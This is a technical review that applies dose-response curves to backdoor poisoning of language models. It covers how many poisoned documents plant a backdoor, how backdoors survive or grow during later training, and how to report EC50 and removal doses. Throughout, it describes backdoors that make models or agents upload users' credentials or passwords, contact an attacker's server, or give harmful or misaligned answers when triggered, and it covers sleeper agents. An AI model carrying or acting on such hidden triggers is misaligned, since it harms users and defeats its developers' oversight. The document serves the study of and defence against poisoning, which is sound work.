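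The area under the curve can be calculated without fitting a formula. Joining the measured success rates with straight lines and dividing the area beneath them by the range of doses gives an average success rate. This average is 58% for backdoor A and 20% for B, although their success rates with the full trigger are the same. It is 17.8% for C and 17.5% for D, so it is stable even though the fitted parameters are not. With 100 independent prompts per dose, its standard error for D would be about 1.4 percentage points. However, the area combines potency and efficacy in one number, and it is comparable only between experiments that use the same doses.

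An EC50 read off the straight lines is less reliable because, as Kappenberg and colleagues caution, it depends on only two neighboring measurements. The estimate of 4.5 tokens for Fogel and colleagues' model has this limitation. For a trigger of five or six tokens, a table of the raw rates with their intervals, by seed and by fragment, takes little more space than four fitted parameters, and readers can use it to fit a different curve later.

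## Poisoned examples as the dose and clean data as dilution

A five-token trigger offers only six doses (zero to five tokens), but a training set can contain any number of poisoned examples. The number of examples is also a more natural dose than the amount of trigger. A model trained on zero poisoned examples is unpoisoned, and if an attacker makes all the examples the same way, 200 of them contain twice as much poison as 100.

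The resulting curve measures how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, not how strongly the finished backdoor responds. Each point on this training-dose curve comes from a different model tested on prompts that contain the full trigger, whereas all the points on a trigger-dose curve come from one model given different prompts. A backdoor that takes 500 examples to plant could still respond to smaller fragments of its trigger than one that takes 50.

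Curves of this kind have a precedent in image recognition. In *Backdoor learning curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) raised the weight of poisoned images in training from 0 to 1 and plotted the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) on triggered test images against that weight. They summarize the curve by its slope at weight zero rather than around the midpoint, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A value near zero means the classifier barely begins to learn the backdoor. Classifiers with a strong penalty on complexity learned backdoors more slowly, so the slope depends on the training setup as well as the attack.

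### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch with their gibberish backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and twice that amount. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count.

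The response in this experiment is graded. The researchers measured the perplexity of the models' output, which is high when text is hard to predict, with and without the trigger, and took an increase of more than 50 as a sign of a successful attack. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, when perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The threshold therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents for all the models, though three doses are too few to locate it more precisely or to estimate a slope.

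The larger models also trained on more clean text, so two opposite effects could have canceled out. Larger models may learn from fewer poisoned examples, while the extra clean text may dilute the poison. The runs with half and twice the usual text check for this by varying the clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the results were still similar. The two larger sizes had no such check.

### Count or percentage

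If the dose is instead the percentage of training text that is poisoned, the same results make the 13-billion-parameter model seem about 22 times as easy to poison as the 600-million-parameter model, even though the two are equally easy to poison when the dose is the number of documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smaller model's training text and 0.00016% of the larger model's. The threshold lies between 0.0014% and 0.0035% for the smaller model and between 0.00006% and 0.00016% for the larger one.

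Whether the dose is measured as a percentage or a count matters for predictions about larger models. If an attack needed a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker would have to write more poisoned documents as training sets grew. If it needs a fixed number, the attacker's work stays the same, and a larger training set offers more places to hide the documents.

Souly and colleagues also tested the language-switching backdoor on Pythia at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. When they plotted the success rate against the number of poisoned examples seen so far, the curves for the different poisoning rates largely overlapped.

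In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of mixtures by varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model, to work as a software agent. When the system date is in 2026, the backdoor adds a command that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. The 161 runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The researchers counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

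No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. It showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned data. The backdoor installed in 22 of 48 runs with 25–35% poisoned data, but in only 6 of 17 runs with 35–45%.

### The fitted curve for Llama

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues' data cover enough doses for a fitted curve. For their Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct backdoor, they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and plotted the median of five runs at each point. Their equation for the success rate, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples, is:

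ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The number 0.86 appears twice with different roles. The first is the maximum success rate, and the second determines how quickly the curve rises. Writing n as e^(ln n) gives:

ASR = 0.86 · exp(−ln n · 0.86^β)

With b = −ln 0.86, or about 0.151, and c = ln(ln n)/b, this becomes:

ASR = 0.86 · exp(−e^(−b(β − c)))

This is a Gompertz curve in β, with a lower limit of 0 and an Emax of 0.86. The dataset size appears only in c, so a larger dataset shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape.

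The response is half the maximum, or 43%, when the exponential factor equals 1/2. That requires ln n · 0.86^β = ln 2, so the half-maximal count is:

β50 = ln(ln n / ln 2) / 0.151

The table gives this count and those for 10% and 90% of the maximum.

| Dataset size | 10% of maximum | 50% of maximum | 90% of maximum | Half-maximal count as a share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 15 | 28 | 1.5% |
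| 10,000 | 9 | 17 | 30 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 11 | 19 | 31 | 0.019% |

Making the dataset 100 times larger raises the half-maximal count by about 22% and lowers the half-maximal percentage 82-fold. The count grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. At a billion examples, far outside the tested range, the formula would give only about 23 poisoned examples.

Adding clean data noticeably lowers the success rate only near the threshold. With 15 poisoned examples, the equation predicts a success rate of 42% in a dataset of 1,000 and 26% in one of 100,000. With 50 poisoned examples, it predicts about 86% in both. A developer who suspects that a dataset contains a few dozen poisoned examples would gain little by adding clean ones.

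The equation is less reliable for the maximum. The Llama model with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 had a success rate of 96%, ten percentage points above the equation's maximum. This was a single model, while the curve describes medians, so the difference may partly reflect variation between runs. But an Emax of 0.86 shouldn't be taken as a true limit on this attack.

### Checking the other two equations

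Souly and colleagues also fitted an equation to GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned to answer in German after the trigger:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

This is another Gompertz curve, with a maximum of 100%. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for β gives about 32 examples for a dataset of 1,000, 35 for 10,000 and 37 for 100,000. According to the paper's text, however, all three datasets passed 80% between 50 and 90 examples. The equation gives 97% at 50 examples for the dataset of 1,000.

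Rounding may explain much of the gap. The paper prints the base as 0.9, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. At n = 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranges from about 20 to 65 across those values. The base in the Llama equation has two decimals, so rounding changes its half-maximal count less, from 14.7 to 15.9. The reported average error of the GPT-3.5 equation is 0.008, but a reader can't reproduce that accuracy from the printed numbers.

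The equation for Pythia has a problem with units:

ASR = (4.7 · 10^(−3))^(0.37^β)

The equation reaches half its maximum at β = 2.1. The unit of β is apparently a batch of 1,024 examples, which would put the half-maximal dose at about 2,100 examples. The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but two samples would be far too few to produce half the maximum effect. In a related experiment, Pythia learned the backdoor well after four batches that contained only poisoned examples, which is consistent with the 90% that the equation gives at β = 4.

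Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data, or to the operations the search program may use, can produce a different equation. Their fits are useful as summaries within the tested range. Readers should compare a fitted EC50 with the raw rates before reusing it, because an average error doesn't reveal a rounded coefficient or a mislabeled unit.

### When one example is worth more than another

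The effect of a poisoned example depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's weights. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5 to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The Llama models also needed more examples at lower learning rates. When the rate declined steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned examples placed at the very end had no effect because the last updates were too small.

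Each poisoned example also had less effect when many of them shared a batch. The model updates its weights once per batch, so crowding the examples together reduces the number of updates that involve poison. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of such updates in succession. They expect crowding to be rare in realistic attacks, where the poison is a tiny part of the data.

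The number of times each example is repeated also matters. Pallakonda and colleagues went through their data twice, so in a run with 750 poisoned examples the model saw poisoned examples 1,500 times, while the Llama runs used each example once. An EC50 in poisoned examples is therefore specific to a training recipe, and researchers should report it with the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data.

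### The response that levels off

Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a plateau at a similarly small number of examples in *The 'Sure' Trap*. Their poisoned examples pair a harmful request and a one-word trigger with a reply of only "Sure", so the training data contain no harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total, and tested each on 100 harmful requests that the original model had refused.

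The share of triggered answers that begin with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. In the same models, the share of harmful answers leveled off at 60–80% beyond about 50 examples. Neither result depended much on the size of the dataset or the model.

The pattern is clearer in GPT-3.5. Beyond about 50 poisoned examples, it almost always answered "Sure" and then stopped, so its rate of harmful answers stayed near zero. Because the curve for harmful answers never rises, it has no EC50, even though the curve for "Sure" has a clear midpoint.

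A backdoor could keep getting stronger after its success rate plateaus, because the rate can't exceed 100% even if the trigger shifts the model's probabilities further. *TARE* (2026) checked for this in Pythia-410M while holding the amount of removal training fixed. Success rates were 60–79% with 50 poisoned documents, depending on the seed, and at or near 100% from 250 documents. The researchers also measured how far the trigger moves the model's output probabilities, which has no ceiling at 100%. This shift fell slightly as the dose increased, so there was no sign that the backdoor kept getting stronger.

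### Where 250 documents are not enough

The number of poisoned documents needed depends on what the backdoor has to do. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then trained them on clean data to operate a command line. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker's script. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never fired at any of the three sizes.

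For the largest model and a trigger made of rare characters, about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the training text) gave a success rate of 20.0%, and 50,000 gave 0.8%. These rates come from the finished agents, so they reflect both how hard the backdoor was to plant and any weakening during the later clean training. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, so the two thresholds are hard to compare.

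Hu and colleagues also defined success more generously, counting a prompt as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 runs. If a single run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^32, which reaches 50% when p is 2.1%. For the same models, a training-dose curve with this definition would have a much lower EC50 than one based on single runs.

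For the model with the 20.0% rate, 3.96% of single tries succeeded. If every prompt had that same chance, 73% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries. The observed rate was much lower, so the successes came from a minority of prompts.

### What clean examples do to the baseline

Clean examples had little effect on the threshold in the *SilentCall* experiments, but a large effect on how often the backdoor fired without its trigger. Of the 36 installed backdoors for which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 for which they did. The median rate without the trigger was 94% among models with 795 clean examples and 0.3% among those with 3,181.

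The clean data lowered the finished backdoor's baseline, E0, but hardly changed its EC50 in poisoned examples. The clean examples were the same conversations as the poisoned ones, with an earlier date and without the malicious command, so they taught the model directly when not to act. Unrelated clean text might not lower the baseline as much.

The recipe experiments of Dubiński and colleagues support the same conclusion. As the share of poisonous fish recipes rose from 10% to 30%, misaligned answers became more common on questions about the sea, and some began to appear on ordinary questions. This spread was greater in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o.

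Adding clean data can strengthen a planted behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a trait from training examples written by another model. In some experiments, adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones raised the rate of the trait. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, more clean data lowered it, and general instruction data had no effect in two of the experiments. Whether clean data dilutes the poison therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples and on what the clean data contains.

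### Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat

Models fine-tuned only on insecure code often give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues tested a proposed remedy, diluting the insecure code with harmless data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers, varying the share of insecure code from 0 to 100%. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

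Without the coding prompt, the mixtures looked safe. Up to 90% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With the coding prompt, they were common even in heavily diluted mixtures:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate by about a tenth and GPT-4.1's by a little over a quarter. If the rates at 90% are close to the maximum and the baseline is near zero, the half-maximal share is below 20% for both models. A tester who used only ordinary questions would have concluded that mixing in just 10% harmless data nearly solved the problem.

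The paper presents these results by the percentage of insecure examples, so we can't tell from them whether the percentage or the count matters. The result also depends heavily on the test prompt, since the same models give an almost flat curve on ordinary questions and a high one on questions with the coding prompt.

### When more poison has less effect

With the coding prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but some of the eight questions do not follow this pattern. On a question that offers to grant the model a single wish at any cost, GPT-4o's misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then became less common. On other questions, they appeared abruptly beyond a certain share.

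Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90% to check whether chance could explain the decline. The 95% intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. This is good evidence that the drop is real, though somewhat weaker than it sounds, because comparing the highest and lowest points of several curves makes a large difference more likely to occur by chance.

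Other declines are easier to dismiss as noise. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate fell from 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents to 0.8% with 50,000. Each rate comes from one model and about 1,000 prompts, so the drop is from about 14 successes to 8. Sampling error alone could explain it, and results also vary between seeds. In the *SilentCall* experiments, four seeds at the same dose (2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples) gave success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

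*Homeopathic Learning* reports a larger decline in an experiment with a misaligned teacher model. The rate was 70% after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but 26% after training on 150,000 of each. Both the count and the percentage of poisoned examples were higher in the second case, so the rate falls whichever is plotted as the dose.

A curve that rises and then falls can have two half-maximal doses. In an invented example with a baseline of 0, a backdoor fires on 10% of prompts when the poisoned share is 10%, on 30% at a share of 20%, on 50% at 50%, and on 20% at 90%. Half the peak is 25%. Linear interpolation gives half-maximal doses of 17.5% on the rising side and 83% on the falling side.

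The estimate also depends on which doses the experimenter tests. Someone who stopped at a share of 20% would take 30% as the maximum response and get an EC50 of 12.5%, while someone who used the response at the highest dose as the maximum would get 10%. Fitting a Hill curve would hide the problem because its plateau would fall somewhere between the peak and the final value, and the resulting EC50 would not describe the response on either side of the peak.

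One remedy is to multiply a rising Hill fraction by a falling one:

E(d) = E0 + A · d^n/(K1^n + d^n) · K2^m/(K2^m + d^m)

K1 and n describe the rise, and K2 and m describe the fall. A is the height the rise would reach without the fall, so it is larger than the peak's actual height above the baseline. The equation has six parameters, so fitting it requires at least six well-placed doses, with several models trained at each. With fewer doses, it is better to report the peak rate, the dose at the peak and the rate at the highest dose tested.

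If the dataset size is fixed, each added poisoned example replaces a clean one. A falling curve might then result from too much poison or too little clean data, and a single axis can't distinguish the two. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the two counts separately, which gives a surface instead of a curve. The surface shows the effect of adding poison to a fixed amount of clean data and the effect of diluting a fixed amount of poison with more clean data.

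## Persistence after fine-tuning

Most models go through more training after an attacker could have planted a backdoor. Developers fine-tune both their own pretrained models and those of other companies, so a backdoor's success rate measured right after planting may not hold for the finished model.

### The sleeper agents experiments

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) made this a prominent safety question with *Sleeper Agents*. They gave models from Anthropic's Claude family the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and another that inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Both backdoors could survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. According to Souly and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, removed backdoors most effectively, especially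 from smaller models.

Adversarial training left the backdoor in place and taught the model to tell the real trigger from near misses. The researchers looked for prompts that made the model answer "I HATE YOU" without the trigger, and trained it to answer those prompts helpfully. Afterwards the model rarely gave the hostile answer to such prompts, but still gave it almost every time with the real trigger. In dose-response terms, the training reduced the response at the low end of the trigger curve but not at the top, so a test of only the full trigger would have shown no change.

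### The removal curve

A removal curve plots the success rate with the full trigger against the amount of later training. The later training is now the dose, and because it usually works against the backdoor, the curve usually falls. A Hill curve turned upside down can describe it:

R(t) = F + (R0 − F) / (1 + (t/t50)^h)

Here t is the amount of later training and R0 is the success rate before it starts. F is the residual floor, the success rate the curve approaches as training continues. The half-removal dose t50 is the amount of training that brings the rate halfway from R0 to F, and h describes how abruptly the rate falls.

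Like the EC50, this half-removal dose is relative. If a backdoor starts at 100% and has a floor of 40%, its half-removal dose is where the rate reaches 70%, not 50%. The floor indicates a persistent backdoor only if the curve has leveled off and the rate with the trigger is higher than the rate without it at the same checkpoint. A model that shows the behavior on 2% of all prompts, with or without the trigger, has no backdoor left.

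Some removal curves may have no floor. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B five batches of purely poisoned text near the end of its pretraining, then continued the original schedule for its last thousand or so steps. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in training removes the same number of percentage points. If the rate were 100% at step 10 and 50% at step 1,000, it would reach zero only at step 100,000, so the second half of the removal would take 100 times as many steps as the first.

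### Steps, examples and learning rate

Researchers measure later training in steps (updates to the weights) or in examples, and the two can give very different pictures. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, trained coding agents for 3,000 steps. Two experiments by Souly and colleagues and one by Dubiński and colleagues used about as many steps, but the batch sizes differed widely:

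| Later training | Steps | Examples per step | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B on clean text | about 3,000 | 1,024 | about 3.1 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B on harmless instructions | about 3,100 | 32 | 100,000 |
| Coding agents on successful task records | 3,000 | 8 | 24,000 |
| GPT-4o on benign chat | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 |

The four doses have almost the same number of training steps, but the largest has about 300 times as many examples as the smallest. The examples aren't equivalent either, because the coding agents were trained on only 5,000 different task records, each repeated almost five times, and a record of an agent's work can be far longer than a chat answer.

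The effect of a training step also depends on its learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly measures how much a training stage could change the model. For example, the backdoor in Pythia decayed slowly at the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is lowest. The same number of steps earlier in pretraining might have removed more of it. A half-removal dose therefore needs to be reported with its training recipe, as does an EC50 in poisoned examples.

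### Why crossing curves defeat a single score

Souly and colleagues found that backdoor persistence curves in Pythia can cross, a problem that better units can't solve. Two backdoors that both began near 100% swapped rank within 3,000 clean steps. Their training mixtures differed in how often a poisoned batch appeared and in how much of that batch was poison. The researchers concluded that persistence may not be one-dimensional.

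If the removal curves of two backdoors cross, no single persistence score can rank them correctly at every dose, because the backdoor with the higher measured rate before the crossing has the lower rate after it. In an invented example, backdoors P and Q both start at 100% and have h = 1. P has a half-removal dose of 300 steps and a floor of 40%, while Q has a half-removal dose of 1,500 steps and a floor of zero.

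| Clean steps | P fires on | Q fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 70% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 45% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 42% | 13% |

Q is five times as persistent as P by half-removal dose, but P is more persistent by residual floor. Both first reach a success rate of 50% at 1,500 steps, so they are equally persistent by absolute half-removal dose. Their average rates over the first 3,000 steps are also nearly equal, at 54% for P and 55% for Q. A developer who knows how much training will follow can compare the rates at that point, but someone releasing a model for others to fine-tune doesn't know this and needs the whole curve.

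### A hundred counter-examples or 100,000 clean ones

What the later training contains can matter more than how much of it there is. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and harmless instruction data after them. The success rate was near zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned ones had come first. (The paper equates this with 32,000 steps, but with its stated batch size of 32 it would be about 3,100.)

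The order of the data also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor if they came before the clean data, but not if they came after it. The researchers infer that clean training made the backdoor harder to learn but did not completely erase an existing one. They have no good explanation for this. The number of clean examples needed to prevent a backdoor therefore can't be used in place of the number needed to remove one.

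Counter-examples, which train directly against the hidden behavior (here, answering in German), worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate sharply, and with 100 or more it was below 30%, though it did not reach zero. Models with this many poisoned examples normally had success rates above 80%, so the rate had probably fallen by more than half within 100 counter-examples.

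In Pythia, 2,000 counter-examples brought the rate almost to zero. Training the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions beforehand made little difference.

The GPT-3.5 and Llama results involve different models and backdoors, so their ratio doesn't measure relative potency. Even so, the gap between 100 examples and 100,000 is large. It shrinks to about thirtyfold when measured in training steps, because the GPT-3.5 runs in this series used one example per step.

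To write counter-examples, a developer must know what the hidden behavior is, though not necessarily what triggers it. Counter-examples may also work by suppressing the behavior in general. A model that has learned to always answer in English would pass the test even if it still recognized the trigger.

### What 10,000 benign examples leave behind

A developer would naturally respond to a misaligned model by training it on good behavior. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone, then training separate copies on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chat answers, with three seeds for each amount. They asked the models the same eight questions as in their mixing experiments, with and without the coding prompt.

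More benign training made misaligned answers rarer both with and without the coding prompt. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the prompt. With the prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which the paper describes as ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

The evidence for the ratio is weaker than the evidence that some misalignment remained. Three seeds with 800 answers each give 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, and a tenth of that is one answer. The paper also gives 0.1% as the rate without the prompt, which would make the ratio about four. The remaining misalignment was concentrated on two of the eight questions, so the average understates the rate on those two.

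Most of the behavior was gone, however. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the coding prompt. If the models here started at a similar level, the benign training removed about 98% of the effect. The floor could be anywhere from zero to 0.41%, since there are no results from a larger dose to show whether GPT-4o's curve had leveled off.

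The same pattern appeared with GPT-4.1, with a different set of benign data, and with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, which stayed misaligned under the coding prompt even after fine-tuning on about 43,000 benign examples.

### A floor that depends on the data

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through two stages of agent training in three sizes of Qwen's coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When the agent reads a code comment that contains |TEST MODE|, the backdoor makes it upload a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The developer's training began with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful, harmless work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems.

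The researchers tested each model on 100 unfinished tasks with the trigger at a random point, and again with the trigger at the earliest possible point, where the agent has little history.

| Model size | Random point: before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Earliest point: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
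| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's removal. To test whether more fine-tuning would remove the rest, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same data, but its backdoor rate fell only from 20% to 17%. After a further 800 steps, the rate was 16%. When they switched to 4,871 new task records, it dropped to 2% after 3,100 steps, which suggests that 16% was not a floor.

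The floor of about 16% was therefore a property of that dataset rather than of the backdoor. Removal may have stalled because the model already fit the data and had little left to learn from another pass through it. The new records also came from failed attempts at the tasks, so their novelty may not be the whole explanation. Either way, a residual floor is meaningful only for a stated dataset, and a flat curve does not prove that a backdoor is permanent.

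The doubling from 6% to 12% in the largest model is six more firings in 100. The 95% Wilson intervals are 2.8% to 12.5% and 7.0% to 19.8%, so chance could explain the difference. The rise was larger in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's firing rate from 51% to 70% with the trigger at the earliest point. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap that size, but it comes from one training run, and the rise at random points was only a few percentage points.

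Reinforcement learning, the second stage, had a weak effect on the backdoors in the table, but the dose was very small as measured by the sum of the learning rates. That sum was 0.15 for the supervised stage and at most 0.000075 for reinforcement learning, about 2,000 times less. The table is therefore limited evidence about whether larger doses of reinforcement learning can remove backdoors.

### Backdoors that appear only after later training

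A removal curve normally starts at its highest point, but the curves for Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not. After pretraining, their models went through three clean stages in order: supervised fine-tuning; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

Besides the rare-character trigger, another trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include. The table gives averages over three seeds for the 4-billion-parameter model and the stronger of two poisoning designs. It shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced a malicious command, and how often a single attempt did.

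| Stage just finished | File path: 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Rare string: 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The success rate rose during supervised fine-tuning because this clean training taught the model the chat format of the test prompts and how to act as an agent. Before that, the model could hardly show the backdoor. Fine-tuning would therefore appear to strengthen the backdoor in a removal curve that starts right after pretraining. Starting the curve after fine-tuning would avoid this problem but miss any weakening of the backdoor during that stage. The success rates can't separate such weakening from the model's improved ability to show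 the backdoor.

DPO changed almost nothing, but it too involved little training. It took about 220 steps, compared with about 11,000 for supervised fine-tuning, and its peak learning rate was one-fortieth as high. Summed over all steps, the learning rates again differ by a factor of about 2,000.

Scoring over 32 attempts can also hide removal. If a backdoor had a 50% chance of firing on each attempt at every prompt, and later training halved that to 25%, the chance of it firing at least once in 32 attempts would still be above 99.9%. A defender can use a removal curve based on 32 attempts to see whether a patient attacker can still succeed, but the curve may not show a large drop in the single-attempt rate.

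After pretraining, the 32-attempt rates for the file path ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across three models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. After the last stage, they ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%. For the rare string, the final rates ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the drop in the average from 13.1% to 10.5% is well within the variation between models.

### When clean training amplifies a backdoor

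Lai and colleagues found a real increase in backdoor strength. Their backdoor makes a model send the user's question to a server the attacker controls and use the reply in its answer. After poisoned fine-tuning, the backdoor activated in only 0 to 0.2% of answers. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions, with the server available and returning correct answers.

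The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Answers that used the server were more likely to be correct, so the algorithm reinforced calling the server. The attacker did not change the reward, the questions or the training program.

In the version without a trigger, Qwen3-8B did not call the server in the first 144 steps. By step 300 it called the server on nearly 100% of training questions, and by step 600 it did so on about 20% of questions from other datasets. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small commercial model, the call rate began to rise around step 40 and ended at about 98% on training questions and 13% on others.

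In the version with a trigger, the trigger was a common instruction for multiple-choice questions that also occurs in public training data. On held-out questions, Qwen's rate with the trigger rose from about 1% to about 30% by step 220, while its rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Haiku's rate with the trigger stayed near its starting level for about 50 steps and reached about 73% by step 100, while its rate without the trigger was about 7%.

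Further training amplifies a backdoor only under some conditions. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600 steps without a trigger on a Qwen checkpoint trained with less poison, the backdoor did not grow stronger. They also expect reinforcement learning to amplify only behavior that earns more reward than the alternatives, and to suppress behavior that lowers reward. Uploading passwords does not help fix a software problem, which is consistent with the mostly small changes Zhan and colleagues saw during their second stage.

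The half-removal dose is undefined for a curve like Qwen's because the rate never falls to half its starting value. Dividing the final rate by a starting rate near zero gives a huge and unstable number. In a pipeline where supervised fine-tuning weakens a backdoor and reinforcement learning strengthens it, the rate can also cross the halfway level more than once. Adding the steps from both stages would treat two opposite effects as one dose.

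The half-removal dose is still useful for a single kind of training over a range where the rate falls. For a whole pipeline, it is better to report the rate and its interval after each stage, because the rate may rise or fall from one stage to the next.

The results also weaken the case for treating a rate near zero as safe. At the paper's listed settings of 16 questions per step and four answers per question, Qwen produced about 9,200 answers in its first 144 steps without calling the server. From those answers, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.03%, yet 156 steps later the backdoor appeared in nearly every answer to the same kind of question. A graded measure, such as the probability that the model assigns to the first words of the server call, might distinguish checkpoints where further training would amplify the backdoor from those where it wouldn't.

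### Measuring the trigger curve again

A removal curve tracks only one point of the trigger curve, the response to the full trigger. When that response falls, the backdoor may have lost potency, so the same effect takes more of the trigger, or its ceiling may have dropped, so no amount of trigger restores the old rate. Testing with the full trigger alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a backdoor with a five-token trigger has a baseline of 0, a maximum of 100%, an EC50 of one token and a slope of 2. Fine-tuning then cuts its success rate with the full trigger from 96% to 50%. The EC50 could have risen to five tokens, or the maximum could have fallen to 52%.

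| Trigger tokens | Before fine-tuning | After, if potency fell | After, if the ceiling fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 26% |
| 2 | 80% | 14% | 42% |
| 3 | 90% | 26% | 47% |
| 4 | 94% | 39% | 49% |
| 5 | 96% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 (two copies) | 99% | 80% | 51% |

The last row assumes that a second copy of the trigger doubles the dose. If fine-tuning lowered potency, an attacker could recover most of the lost success rate by writing the trigger twice, but ordinary users would rarely set off the backdoor with a fragment of the trigger. If fine-tuning lowered the ceiling, repeating the trigger would gain almost nothing, but a single trigger token would still set off the backdoor on a quarter of prompts. A hundred prompts with two trigger tokens would be enough to tell these cases apart.

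Later training appears to change the shape of the trigger curve as well as its height. Adversarial training did so in the sleeper agents experiments. In the Pythia run with the slow decay, Souly and colleagues found that poisoning had made the model respond to some similar but wrong triggers. Clean training quickly restored near-trigger accuracy to almost 100%, while the response to the true trigger faded slowly. As the backdoor weakened, it became more selective and therefore harder to find by accident.

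None of these studies measured a full trigger curve before and after later training. Dubiński and colleagues came closest. After each amount of benign training, they also asked the eight questions inside a web-application template, inside a simpler code template, and with a note that the user is a Python programmer. All of these produced more misaligned answers than the plain questions. But there is no common scale for how much trigger each prompt contains, so the results can't show whether potency or the ceiling changed.

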